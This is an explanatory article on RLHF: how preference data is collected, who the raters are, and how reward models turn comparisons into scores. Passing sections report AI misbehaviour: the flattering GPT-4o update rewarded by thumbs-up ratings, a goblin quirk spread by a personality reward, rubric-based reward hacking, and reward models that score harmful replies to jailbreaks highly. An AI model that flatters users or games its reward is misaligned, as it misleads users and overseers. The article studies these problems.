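# How human preference data and reward models shape language model behaviour

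## From text prediction to a trained assistant

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers turn these models into chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude by training them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this training has relied on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict these judgements and the developer adjusts the language model until it produces answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF affects a chatbot's tone, the length of its answers, what it refuses and how readily it contradicts the user. It can also train the chatbot to give answers that people preferred by mistake or because they were too easily pleased.

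### What a text predictor does with a question

The pieces of text are tokens, meaning words or fragments of words. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the probability of a passage as a product with one factor per token. For a passage of three tokens this is

p(s₁, s₂, s₃) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂),

where the last factor is the probability of the third token given the two before it. During pretraining, the developer adjusts the network's parameters so that a very large body of text, much of it from the web, becomes as probable as possible. The network picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason along the way. It generates text by drawing a token, adding it to the passage and drawing the next.

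A network trained only in this way continues a question as if it were the beginning of a document. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly names George W. Bush, but then adds irrelevant text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has been through RLHF and other training after pretraining, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

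Pretraining had therefore already supplied most of the knowledge, and the problem lies in its objective. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Imitating better text helps only up to a point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) notes that the usual training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong synonym, and that it rewards the model for reproducing bad human writing as well as good.

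Suppose a user who believes Sydney is the capital of Australia asks for help planning a visit to the capital. The model can go along with the mistake and describe Sydney, or it can correct the user and name Canberra. A pure text predictor does neither consistently. The web contains travel pages that repeat the error and forum threads that correct it, and the model's continuation depends on which of them the user's message resembles. An assistant needs a consistent policy for such cases, which someone has to choose.

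### Imitation, scoring, optimisation

The best-known version of the standard recipe comes from Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who turned GPT-3, the company's text predictor, into a family of models called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and took prompts both from them and from customers trying out earlier versions of the models.

The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for this stage. For the Sydney question, a contractor might write a reply that politely mentions Canberra and then gives the itinerary. Such examples teach the model to follow a question with an answer. The method is expensive because somebody has to write every example. Liu and colleagues also point out that for qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity, there is rarely one correct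 text that a model could copy.

The next step is to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts and asked them to rank the answers. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt with a label for the preferred one, so a ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The people who supply such labels are called raters. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter language model with its last layer replaced so that it output a single number for an answer instead of probabilities for the next token. Training pushed the number for the preferred answer above the number for the other answer in the pair.

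In the last stage, policy optimisation, the language model being trained, now called the policy, writes an answer to each prompt, and the reward model scores it without a human rater. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The InstructGPT run used 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. Because a reward model is reliable only for answers somewhat like those it was trained on, the procedure also applies a penalty, called the KL penalty, when the policy drifts away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model it started from. Ouyang and colleagues found that the process made the model worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text back into the training.

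The developer can then collect fresh comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the process. A shorter method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The term "preference training" covers both methods.

According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate one particular text token by token, while preference training judges the answer as a whole and shows the model what to avoid as well as what to produce. In the Sydney case, if raters usually chose the correction over the agreeable reply, the reward model learns to score corrections higher and the policy shifts towards them. The same process makes the policy agree more if raters usually chose the agreeable reply.

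### Why developers ask for comparisons

Learning from comparisons is older than chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that rises when the system does well. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to define cleaning a table or scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensors. A rough formula tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the person who wrote it wanted. Demonstrating the task doesn't work either when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. Even in these cases, people can recognise the right behaviour when they see it.

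Christiano and colleagues therefore had raters watch two clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. They chose this format because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Asking a person about every move would have taken far too much time, so they trained a reward model on the choices and used it in place of the rater, who saw less than 1% of what the system did. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks for which a true reward existed. It also taught a simulated robot to do repeated backflips, for which the researchers had no formula, from 900 comparisons they made themselves in under an hour.

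In the same experiments, a system trained on human choices never got past the first level of the game Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. People can often judge what they could not produce, but only if they can see and know enough to do so. A rater who also thinks Sydney is Australia's capital will, in good faith, give a lower score to an answer that corrects the mistake.

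There is no formula for what makes a chatbot "helpful". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's public rulebook for its models and explains that a short instruction to be helpful and safe would not be enough, because the meaning of those words depends on context and on value judgements that greater intelligence does not settle. One example is a request for a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the rulebook, the model should write the plan, and a reply that dwells on the ethics of the business is a violation. Many thoughtful people would choose differently. Comparisons let a developer train on such choices without first stating the principle behind them, which is convenient but means the principle may never be stated.

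### Summaries, then instructions

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text at scale by training models to summarise Reddit posts, using almost 65,000 comparisons. In 61% of cases, people preferred the summary from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the one the post's author had written. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from length, because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which cover more. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time.

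InstructGPT extended the method from summarising to whatever customers typed, which was mostly open-ended writing and brainstorming. In the result that made the method famous, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to get it to follow instructions.

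These figures compare the fully trained model with an untuned one, so they include the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter model that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning gives a better estimate of what the reward model and policy optimisation added. InstructGPT was preferred to that model about 73% of the time, which is still a large effect.

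The choice of data mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, and raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times in five. Such collections tend to contain tasks with answers a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

A separate group of raters, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. This suggests that the original raters were not simply rewarding a model trained to their own taste, although both groups came from the same contracting firms. These ratings measured only preference. On other measures, toxic output fell only modestly, and scores on two tests of bias did not significantly improve. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences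 of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim to have captured "human values".

### Several rewards at once

The main training steps remain the same, but developers now combine the reward model trained on raters' choices with other sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. The company starts from a pretrained model, fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning with rewards from a variety of sources. The criteria include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. According to OpenAI, the choice of reward signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

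The signals differ in where the judgement comes from:

- Human preferences are choices between answers, made by paid raters, experts or users of the product.
- AI feedback is the same kind of judgement made by a model, often following written rules. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), for example, lists rankings of possible responses among the training data that Claude itself generates.
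- Rubrics are written lists of criteria, which a model typically checks one at a time before a program combines the results into a score.
- Verifiable rewards come from checking the answer directly, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a result with a known solution.

None of these determines how much to reward each quality. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even in mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is correct, a developer may also want to reward style or a sensible length. Rubrics make the criteria visible, which is an improvement over a single opaque score, but they are still proxies for quality. In one experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model as it was before that training.

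Some invented numbers for the Sydney question show why the weights matter. Suppose the reply that corrects the user scores 1 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, and the reply that goes along scores 0 and 0.9. With 70% of the weight on correctness, the correction wins 0.82 to 0.27. With 30%, it loses 0.58 to 0.63. The order flips once correctness has less than a third of the weight, even though the individual scores stay the same. Developers often set such weights by judgement. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines an overall score, a rubric score and checks run in code, and shifts weight away from the overall score as training proceeds. The schedule is based on intuition, with no systematic test of alternatives, and the method has no special way to handle cases where the scores sharply disagree.

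OpenAI published its 2025 account after a change of this kind went wrong. An update to its GPT-4o model that April added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant for one optional ChatGPT personality, "Nerdy". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the personality.

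The quirk probably spread through supervised fine-tuning, where developers reuse a model's answers as training examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5. The next model can therefore learn a quirk of an earlier reward by imitation, before any reward model has scored its answers. A slightly greater readiness to agree about Sydney would be much harder to find than goblins, which are easy to spot.

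Some laboratories now rely less on human judgements for this training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes using simple automatic checks wherever a task allows them. For other tasks, the developers replaced the conventional reward model with the model being trained, which judges responses using rubrics, and they needed only a small set of human annotations. Anthropic still uses paid human feedback. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training towards the values in the company's constitution, as well as hiring crowd workers through outside platforms to help improve its models by selecting the responses they prefer.

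## Preference data: who compares answers, and under what instructions

The reward model is trained only on preference pairs, not on the raters' instructions or reasons, or on answers the raters weren't shown. Before any rating begins, the people who choose the prompts, answers, raters and instructions have therefore already determined much of what the model can learn.

### From prompt to stored label

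OpenAI began InstructGPT by asking contractors to invent prompts, because few customers were sending instructions to the original GPT-3. Customers eventually supplied about four fifths of the prompts for the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from any one customer. More than 96% of the material was in English. For most of the project, customers got access through a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees, which biased the sample towards people in the company's networks.

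Anthropic's raters wrote the prompts themselves. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat window in which a rater types a message, gets two answers and picks one. The conversation then continues from the chosen answer. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons.

The two answers usually come from the model the developer is training or a closely related one. Researchers call such data "on-policy". Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, explains that each model writes in its own way, so comparing a model's own answers is a more dependable guide to improving it than comparing answers from elsewhere. Bai and colleagues first showed raters answers from a lightly adapted language model, then answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several drafts,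 most often 16. For the last five weeks, the answers came from RLHF models that they retrained about once a week. The later batches added high-quality answers, which had been scarce in the earlier data.

A preference label shows only how two answers compare. Lambert points out that both may be wrong, in which case "chosen" means less wrong, or clearer, than the other.

Before ranking the answers to a prompt, InstructGPT contractors scored each one from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or ignored the instruction. They did not know where the customer meant to use the text, so they had to guess the customer's intent from the prompt alone.

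Other developers ask raters to choose between two answers on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point version, which runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point version with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Anthropic used eight points and told raters who found the answers equally good or bad to press a button near the middle. Bai and colleagues then left the weakest preferences out of the dataset, so these ties never reached the reward model. Each remaining comparison recorded only which answer was "chosen" and which was "rejected", and all had equal weight, so a strong preference counted no more than a mild one. OpenAI allowed ties in its rankings but dropped them before training.

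Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair of answers for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They used a scale from −3 to +3 without a zero, where a positive number favours the second answer. Suppose five raters give +2, +1, +1, −1 and −3. The researchers keep the three votes that agree most, here +2, +1 and +1, average them to 1.33 and round to 1, "slightly better". The two votes for the first answer have no effect on the result. If even the three closest votes lie more than two points apart, the researchers discard the pair because they assume that the task was too subjective or that a rater missed something important. Pairs that average to zero stay in the public dataset, but the researchers do not train the reward model on them.

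### What counts as better

OpenAI published an excerpt from its InstructGPT labelling instructions, which asked for answers that are helpful, truthful and harmless and defined each word with examples. A helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if the user worded it badly. A truthful answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" rejects the premise rather than calling the matter unclear. When these qualities conflicted, raters were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. An answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless could still rank higher, provided the task was outside high-stakes fields such as therapy, loan applications, and medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

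The published excerpt comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, which put truth and harmlessness above helpfulness. When OpenAI collected the training labels for InstructGPT, it told raters to put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the evaluation order reflected what they really cared about, but that using it in training would have meant deciding when a model should refuse, which they left for later work. The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those used in the final evaluations.

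The difference matters for the user who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital. Under the evaluation rules, raters should prefer the correction to a misleading itinerary. A rater following the training rules could defend a good Sydney itinerary as what the user wanted. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, when a question has a false premise, raters should generally prefer the answer that addresses it.

NVIDIA's guidelines also rank the qualities in more detail than OpenAI's excerpt. Overall helpfulness comes first, then correctness, then clarity, while length and difficulty of language only break ties. Within correctness, following the user's instructions comes before factual accuracy. In one worked example, the user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong ranks above one that names England and gets both right, because the user asked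 for the winner.

Under the guidelines, raters should also skip certain prompts, including requests for unsafe content and requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, whatever the user's purpose. A reward model trained only on this data has no direct examples of what these raters would have wanted from an answer about symptoms or a contract.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues left more to the raters, mostly letting them interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. They did tell raters that "lying isn't helpful" and gave examples. If a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, for instance, raters should never reward an exact figure, because the model has no way of knowing it. Such instructions change the data only if raters have the time and inclination to follow them, and these had limited effect. Raters often preferred answers containing web addresses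 that did not work, even though links are among the easiest things to check.

For the harmlessness half of the data, Anthropic asked raters to provoke the model into bad behaviour and to pick the *more* harmful answer at each turn. This let them explore how badly a conversation could go, but it also kept moving conversations away from good behaviour. Bai and colleagues came to believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have raters choose the better answer.

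The instructions given to raters can affect how the model behaves. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT listed the relevant factors and gave several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would almost certainly burst. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged like this partly because they had asked raters to reward humility about what can be known. They did not test this, and wrote that how different instructions affect the labels and the model still needed study.

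Researchers can also give raters no definition of a good answer. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people talk to chatbots about subjects of their choice and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but hid it from the raters, so that earlier scores would not influence later ones. The researchers wanted to learn what people prefer when nobody tells them what a good answer is. Without a shared definition, two raters who both give a 70 may not mean the same thing.

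### Who the raters are and how often they agree

OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors with a screening test. Candidates did well if they wrote careful replies to delicate prompts, and if they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers as the researchers did, with a soft threshold of 75% agreement. The test therefore partly selected for people who shared the researchers' judgements. Of the 19 contractors who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

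Anthropic recruited mainly from US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Early on, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep by reading samples of their conversations, assuming that people who write well also judge well. They did not filter workers by the quality of their labels. Among 115 general workers who answered a survey, 82% were white and nearly two thirds had a degree.

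Raters who share instructions still disagree often. In the InstructGPT project, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a separate group did so 77% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues report 72% to 73% agreement on their summaries. At Anthropic, researchers agreed with raters only about 63% of the time. Choosing at random between two answers would produce 50% agreement.

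Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness or oversight. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed among themselves about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. Discussion evidently resolves much of the disagreement, although colleagues who talk may also simply go along with each other. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater because of cost, so nobody could tell a mistake from a real difference of opinion.

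Strictly filtering out raters who disagree can also remove some of the people doing the most demanding work. Bai and colleagues tried having raters review one another's conversations and found that people who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the choices were harder.

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. This statistic measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is not comparable with the 73% figure. The researchers calculated kappa after removing outlying votes and the pairs with the most disagreement, so it describes the filtered dataset more than the raters.

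The firm that manages the raters may influence the labels too. Raters working through Scale AI, who judged the general, science and coding pairs, often called one answer clearly better. Raters at a second firm, Translated, who judged the pairs in other languages, hedged more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgements. Easier prompts in the multilingual set could also explain the gap.

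### The public datasets compared

The best-known public collections serve different purposes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the largest, Community Alignment, and compared it with Anthropic's data and PRISM.

| Dataset | Size | Raters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless (2022) | 169,352 comparisons | Mostly US crowd workers | Training an assistant to help and to resist provocation |
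| PRISM (2024) | 68,371 scored answers in 8,011 conversations | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Studying disagreement on values and controversies |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | 40,476 pairs | More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions | Training reward models for general use, science, code and 13 languages besides English |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 people in five countries | Learning preferences that differ between people |

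Raters can come from many countries and still be concentrated in a few. For HelpSteer3's general questions, 85% of the raters were in the United States, Britain or Canada. The coding raters were more spread out, with a quarter in the United States, a fifth in India and 15% in Egypt. Raters needed a relevant degree for the science questions and software work experience for the coding ones.

UltraFeedback (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human raters to score answers, and later users of the dataset commonly paired the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen weaker one. Wang and colleagues accept that GPT-4's labels were better than careless human ones, but argue that the dataset can be no more accurate than GPT-4. On RewardBench, a test of picking the better answer, GPT-4 was right 86% of the time, well behind the best reward models trained on good human data. GPT-4 also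 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. Wang and colleagues were presenting a rival dataset of human labels, but they also note, independently of their own results, that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which have the strongest models, were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025.

Companies also collect feedback from their chatbots' users, who can rate a single answer thumbs up or thumbs down, or choose between two answers shown side by side. Unlike a contractor, a user knows what the question was for. But users have no instructions, nobody checks their ratings, and the data comes only from those who choose to respond. A thumbs up or thumbs down applies to one answer, so it does not form a preference pair, although some training methods can use it directly. A side-by-side choice can provide very little information when the two answers have almost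 the same content, as in a ChatGPT example that Lambert reproduces.

Users who rate answers have usually also written the prompt, and may favour an answer that shares the beliefs they expressed in it. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be used directly as a reward in training, as they were for the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Lambert notes that other companies may use such data only to compare models, and that practice depends on the product.

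### What a narrow pool misses

Before the PRISM participants talked to any chatbot, Kirk and colleagues asked them how important various qualities were. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, giving them average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, with scores averaging 54 and spread across the whole range. This suggests that a narrow pool of raters might do little harm when judging whether an answer is accurate and well written, but much more when the answer touches on religion, family or politics. The survey is a rough guide, however, because participants' survey answers were only weakly related to how they rated real conversations.

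PRISM covers 75 countries, but all its participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Their backgrounds somewhat influenced what they chose to talk about, but people of many backgrounds raised each topic.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more representative survey, with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in a local language and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had prepared to differ along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). In every country, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations.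 A properly drawn sample from a single country would therefore contain much of this disagreement, though a few dozen crowd workers may not.

The researchers then put the same prompts to 21 language models. Almost all the English answers reflected secular and self-expression values, and they covered only 41% of the preferences people had shown. This also affects data collection, because raters usually choose between answers that a model has written. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, a religious rater can only pick the best secular one, and the label records a preference the rater doesn't have. Only 15% of sets of four answers sampled the ordinary way contained at least one that leaned traditional, and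 30% contained at least one that leaned towards survival values.

Recruiting a more varied group of raters is not enough if the answers they compare express similar values. Zhang and colleagues tested two sets of answers to PRISM's prompts. For each set, a GPT-4o judge labelled which answer better fitted a given value, and the researchers fine-tuned models on the labels. The first set was PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. Fine-tuning on these answers hardly improved how often models matched the target value. For the second set, the researchers asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". Models fine-tuned on these answers beat the versions without fine-tuning about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge labelled the data and graded the results, so the experiment tests what models can learn from the data, not whether people would like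 the resulting models.

Community Alignment uses this method. For the opening prompt of each conversation, raters see three deliberately varied answers and one default answer from Meta's Llama model. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and raters explain their choice in 44% of them. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how raters' opinions differ, whereas Anthropic's data and PRISM have one rater per prompt. A standard reward model still gives each answer a single score, even when raters disagree.

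### Why outsiders can seldom check the chain

Testing whether an instruction caused a behaviour, such as whether the request for humility made InstructGPT hedge, requires the exact instructions given to raters, all the labels including the discarded ones, and the trained model. Almost nobody outside the laboratories has all of these for a commercial chatbot. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

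HelpSteer3 comes fairly close, since NVIDIA published the labels and the full guidelines, and reported the results of training models on the labels. But its raters judged answers from 17 different models rather than successive versions of one assistant. The same limit applies to Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues, revised February 2026). Researchers can use these datasets to study how preference data works in general, but not to learn why a particular company's chatbot refuses one request and grants another.

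Some of the secrecy is contractual. Laboratories usually buy labels from specialist firms, and Lambert reports that the default terms often forbid the buyer from publishing them. The data is also expensive. A contract of around $500,000, which Lambert considers small, might cover weekly deliveries for six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard much of the earliest work. A company that has paid for several rounds of data has little reason to share it with competitors. Lambert also says that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

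Publishing the guidelines would help, but raters also learn what counts as a better answer from messages exchanged during the work. OpenAI rewrote its instructions during the InstructGPT project and answered contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic discussed such cases with its regular raters on Slack and sent them new suggestions there.

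## Reward models: turning comparisons into a score

A reward model has to learn scores from preference pairs that contain none, made by raters who often disagree.

### A language model that outputs a number

As a language model reads a text, it turns the text into a long list of numbers, and its last layer converts the list into probabilities for the next token. The list has 4,096 entries in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. A reward model replaces the last layer with one that multiplies each entry by a weight and sums the results, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain. The model reads the prompt followed by the answer, and the new layer typically uses the list at the final token, because by then the model has processed the whole text. The result is one number for the whole answer, with no indication of which sentence raised or lowered it.

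The rest of the network starts out unchanged, so a reward model inherits much of the language model's knowledge. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several language models. On mathematics, those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on Llama models ten times larger, because Qwen is good at mathematics. Reward models also inherit the language model's preferences, according to audits such as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

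Training requires a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%.

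Training then minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model predicts the raters' choices badly. For one preference pair it is

loss = ln(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))),

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice.

In one training step, the reward model scores both answers in every pair of a batch. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) used batches of 10,240 pairs for its final models. The training program computes the average loss, works out how each parameter affects it, and changes all the parameters slightly so that chosen answers tend to score higher and rejected ones lower. Pairs that the model predicted badly have more effect on the update. If the chosen answer already leads by 2, the formula gives a 12% probability that the rater would prefer the rejected one, so the pair pushes the scores apart with a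 strength of 0.12. If the chosen answer trails by 2, the strength is 0.88. Because the model uses the same parameters to score every answer, each step also shifts the scores of similar answers that no rater has seen.

### From a split vote to a score gap

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 40% prefer one that names Canberra. The average loss depends only on the raters' choices, not on which answer is correct, and it is lowest when the formula's probability equals the raters' share. The gap d between the two scores must therefore satisfy 1/(1 + exp(−d)) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, in favour of Sydney. At this gap the two groups of raters balance, because out of every ten raters, six push the gap up with a strength of 0.4 each and four push it down with a strength of 0.6 each.

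A 90% majority would produce a gap of 2.20. If the raters are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Something else has to keep the scores finite, such as a small penalty on large scores or ending training early.

Most datasets have one rater per pair, so no single pair shows a 60/40 split. The reward model estimates the split from many prompts in which a user holds a mistaken belief and some raters chose the agreeable answer while others didn't. The fitted gap between the two answers' scores is the same whether six raters in ten always prefer the agreeable answer or every rater picks it 60% of the time.

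Only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Scores of 1.405 and 1 fit the Sydney data as well as −7 and −7.405, because both pairs differ by 0.405. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores wouldn't change how well they fit the data. If a travel itinerary scores 4 and a tax explanation scores 2, the itinerary therefore isn't necessarily the better answer.

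### What one score does to disagreement

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists what a reward model combines into one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the interface they used. The theoretical justification comes from the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single scale can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet a few consistency conditions. Lambert argues that raters meet essentially none of these conditions, since their preferences drift and depend on framing. The theorem also applies only to one person's preferences, whereas a reward model pools those of many people.

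Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the pooling does. They call anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model "hidden context", including who the rater is and which instructions the rater was following. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count here is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers.

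Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. If 80% prefer other content, the score gap in favour of that content is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The gap stays the same however badly the remaining 20% need the money, because the labels don't record how strongly people feel.

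The majority at least gets what it wants in that case, but nobody does in the following invented example. Raters compare four replies to the message "I'm struggling with a loss". One draws on faith, one is firmly secular, one offers vague sympathy, and one offers the same sympathy in clumsy wording. Half the raters are religious and half are not. The first two columns give each group's private opinion of the replies, out of 10.

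| Reply | Religious raters | Secular raters | Average | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws on faith | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| Firmly secular | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| Vague sympathy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 67% | 0.53 |
| Vague and clumsy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% | −0.53 |

The vague reply gets the highest score although both groups think it is poor. It leads only because it beats the clumsy version every time. Without the clumsy version, the other three replies would tie. The scores also don't match the votes. A lead of 0.53 implies that 63% of raters prefer vague sympathy to the reply that draws on faith, but only half do.

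A rule that discounts strong feelings has some merit. A developer might be content with a bland reply that offends nobody, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that serving whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. They also prove that if disagreement is random noise of the same kind for every answer, the scores rank answers by average benefit. With enough data, errors from ordinary carelessness therefore mostly cancel out, but lasting differences between groups of people still affect the scores.

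Changing the loss function cannot solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit. A religious rater who values two replies at 10 and 3 gives the same label as one who values them at 4 and 3. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. A rater who wants one answer to win can help it by voting against its strongest rival, even when they prefer that rival to the other answer shown.

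### Keeping more than one number

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others had compared answers for harm. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then gave the models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful reply 52% of the time. The one trained on harmlessness did so only 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to an innocent prompt. The combined model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time, so a very helpful answer to a harmful request could still get a high score overall.

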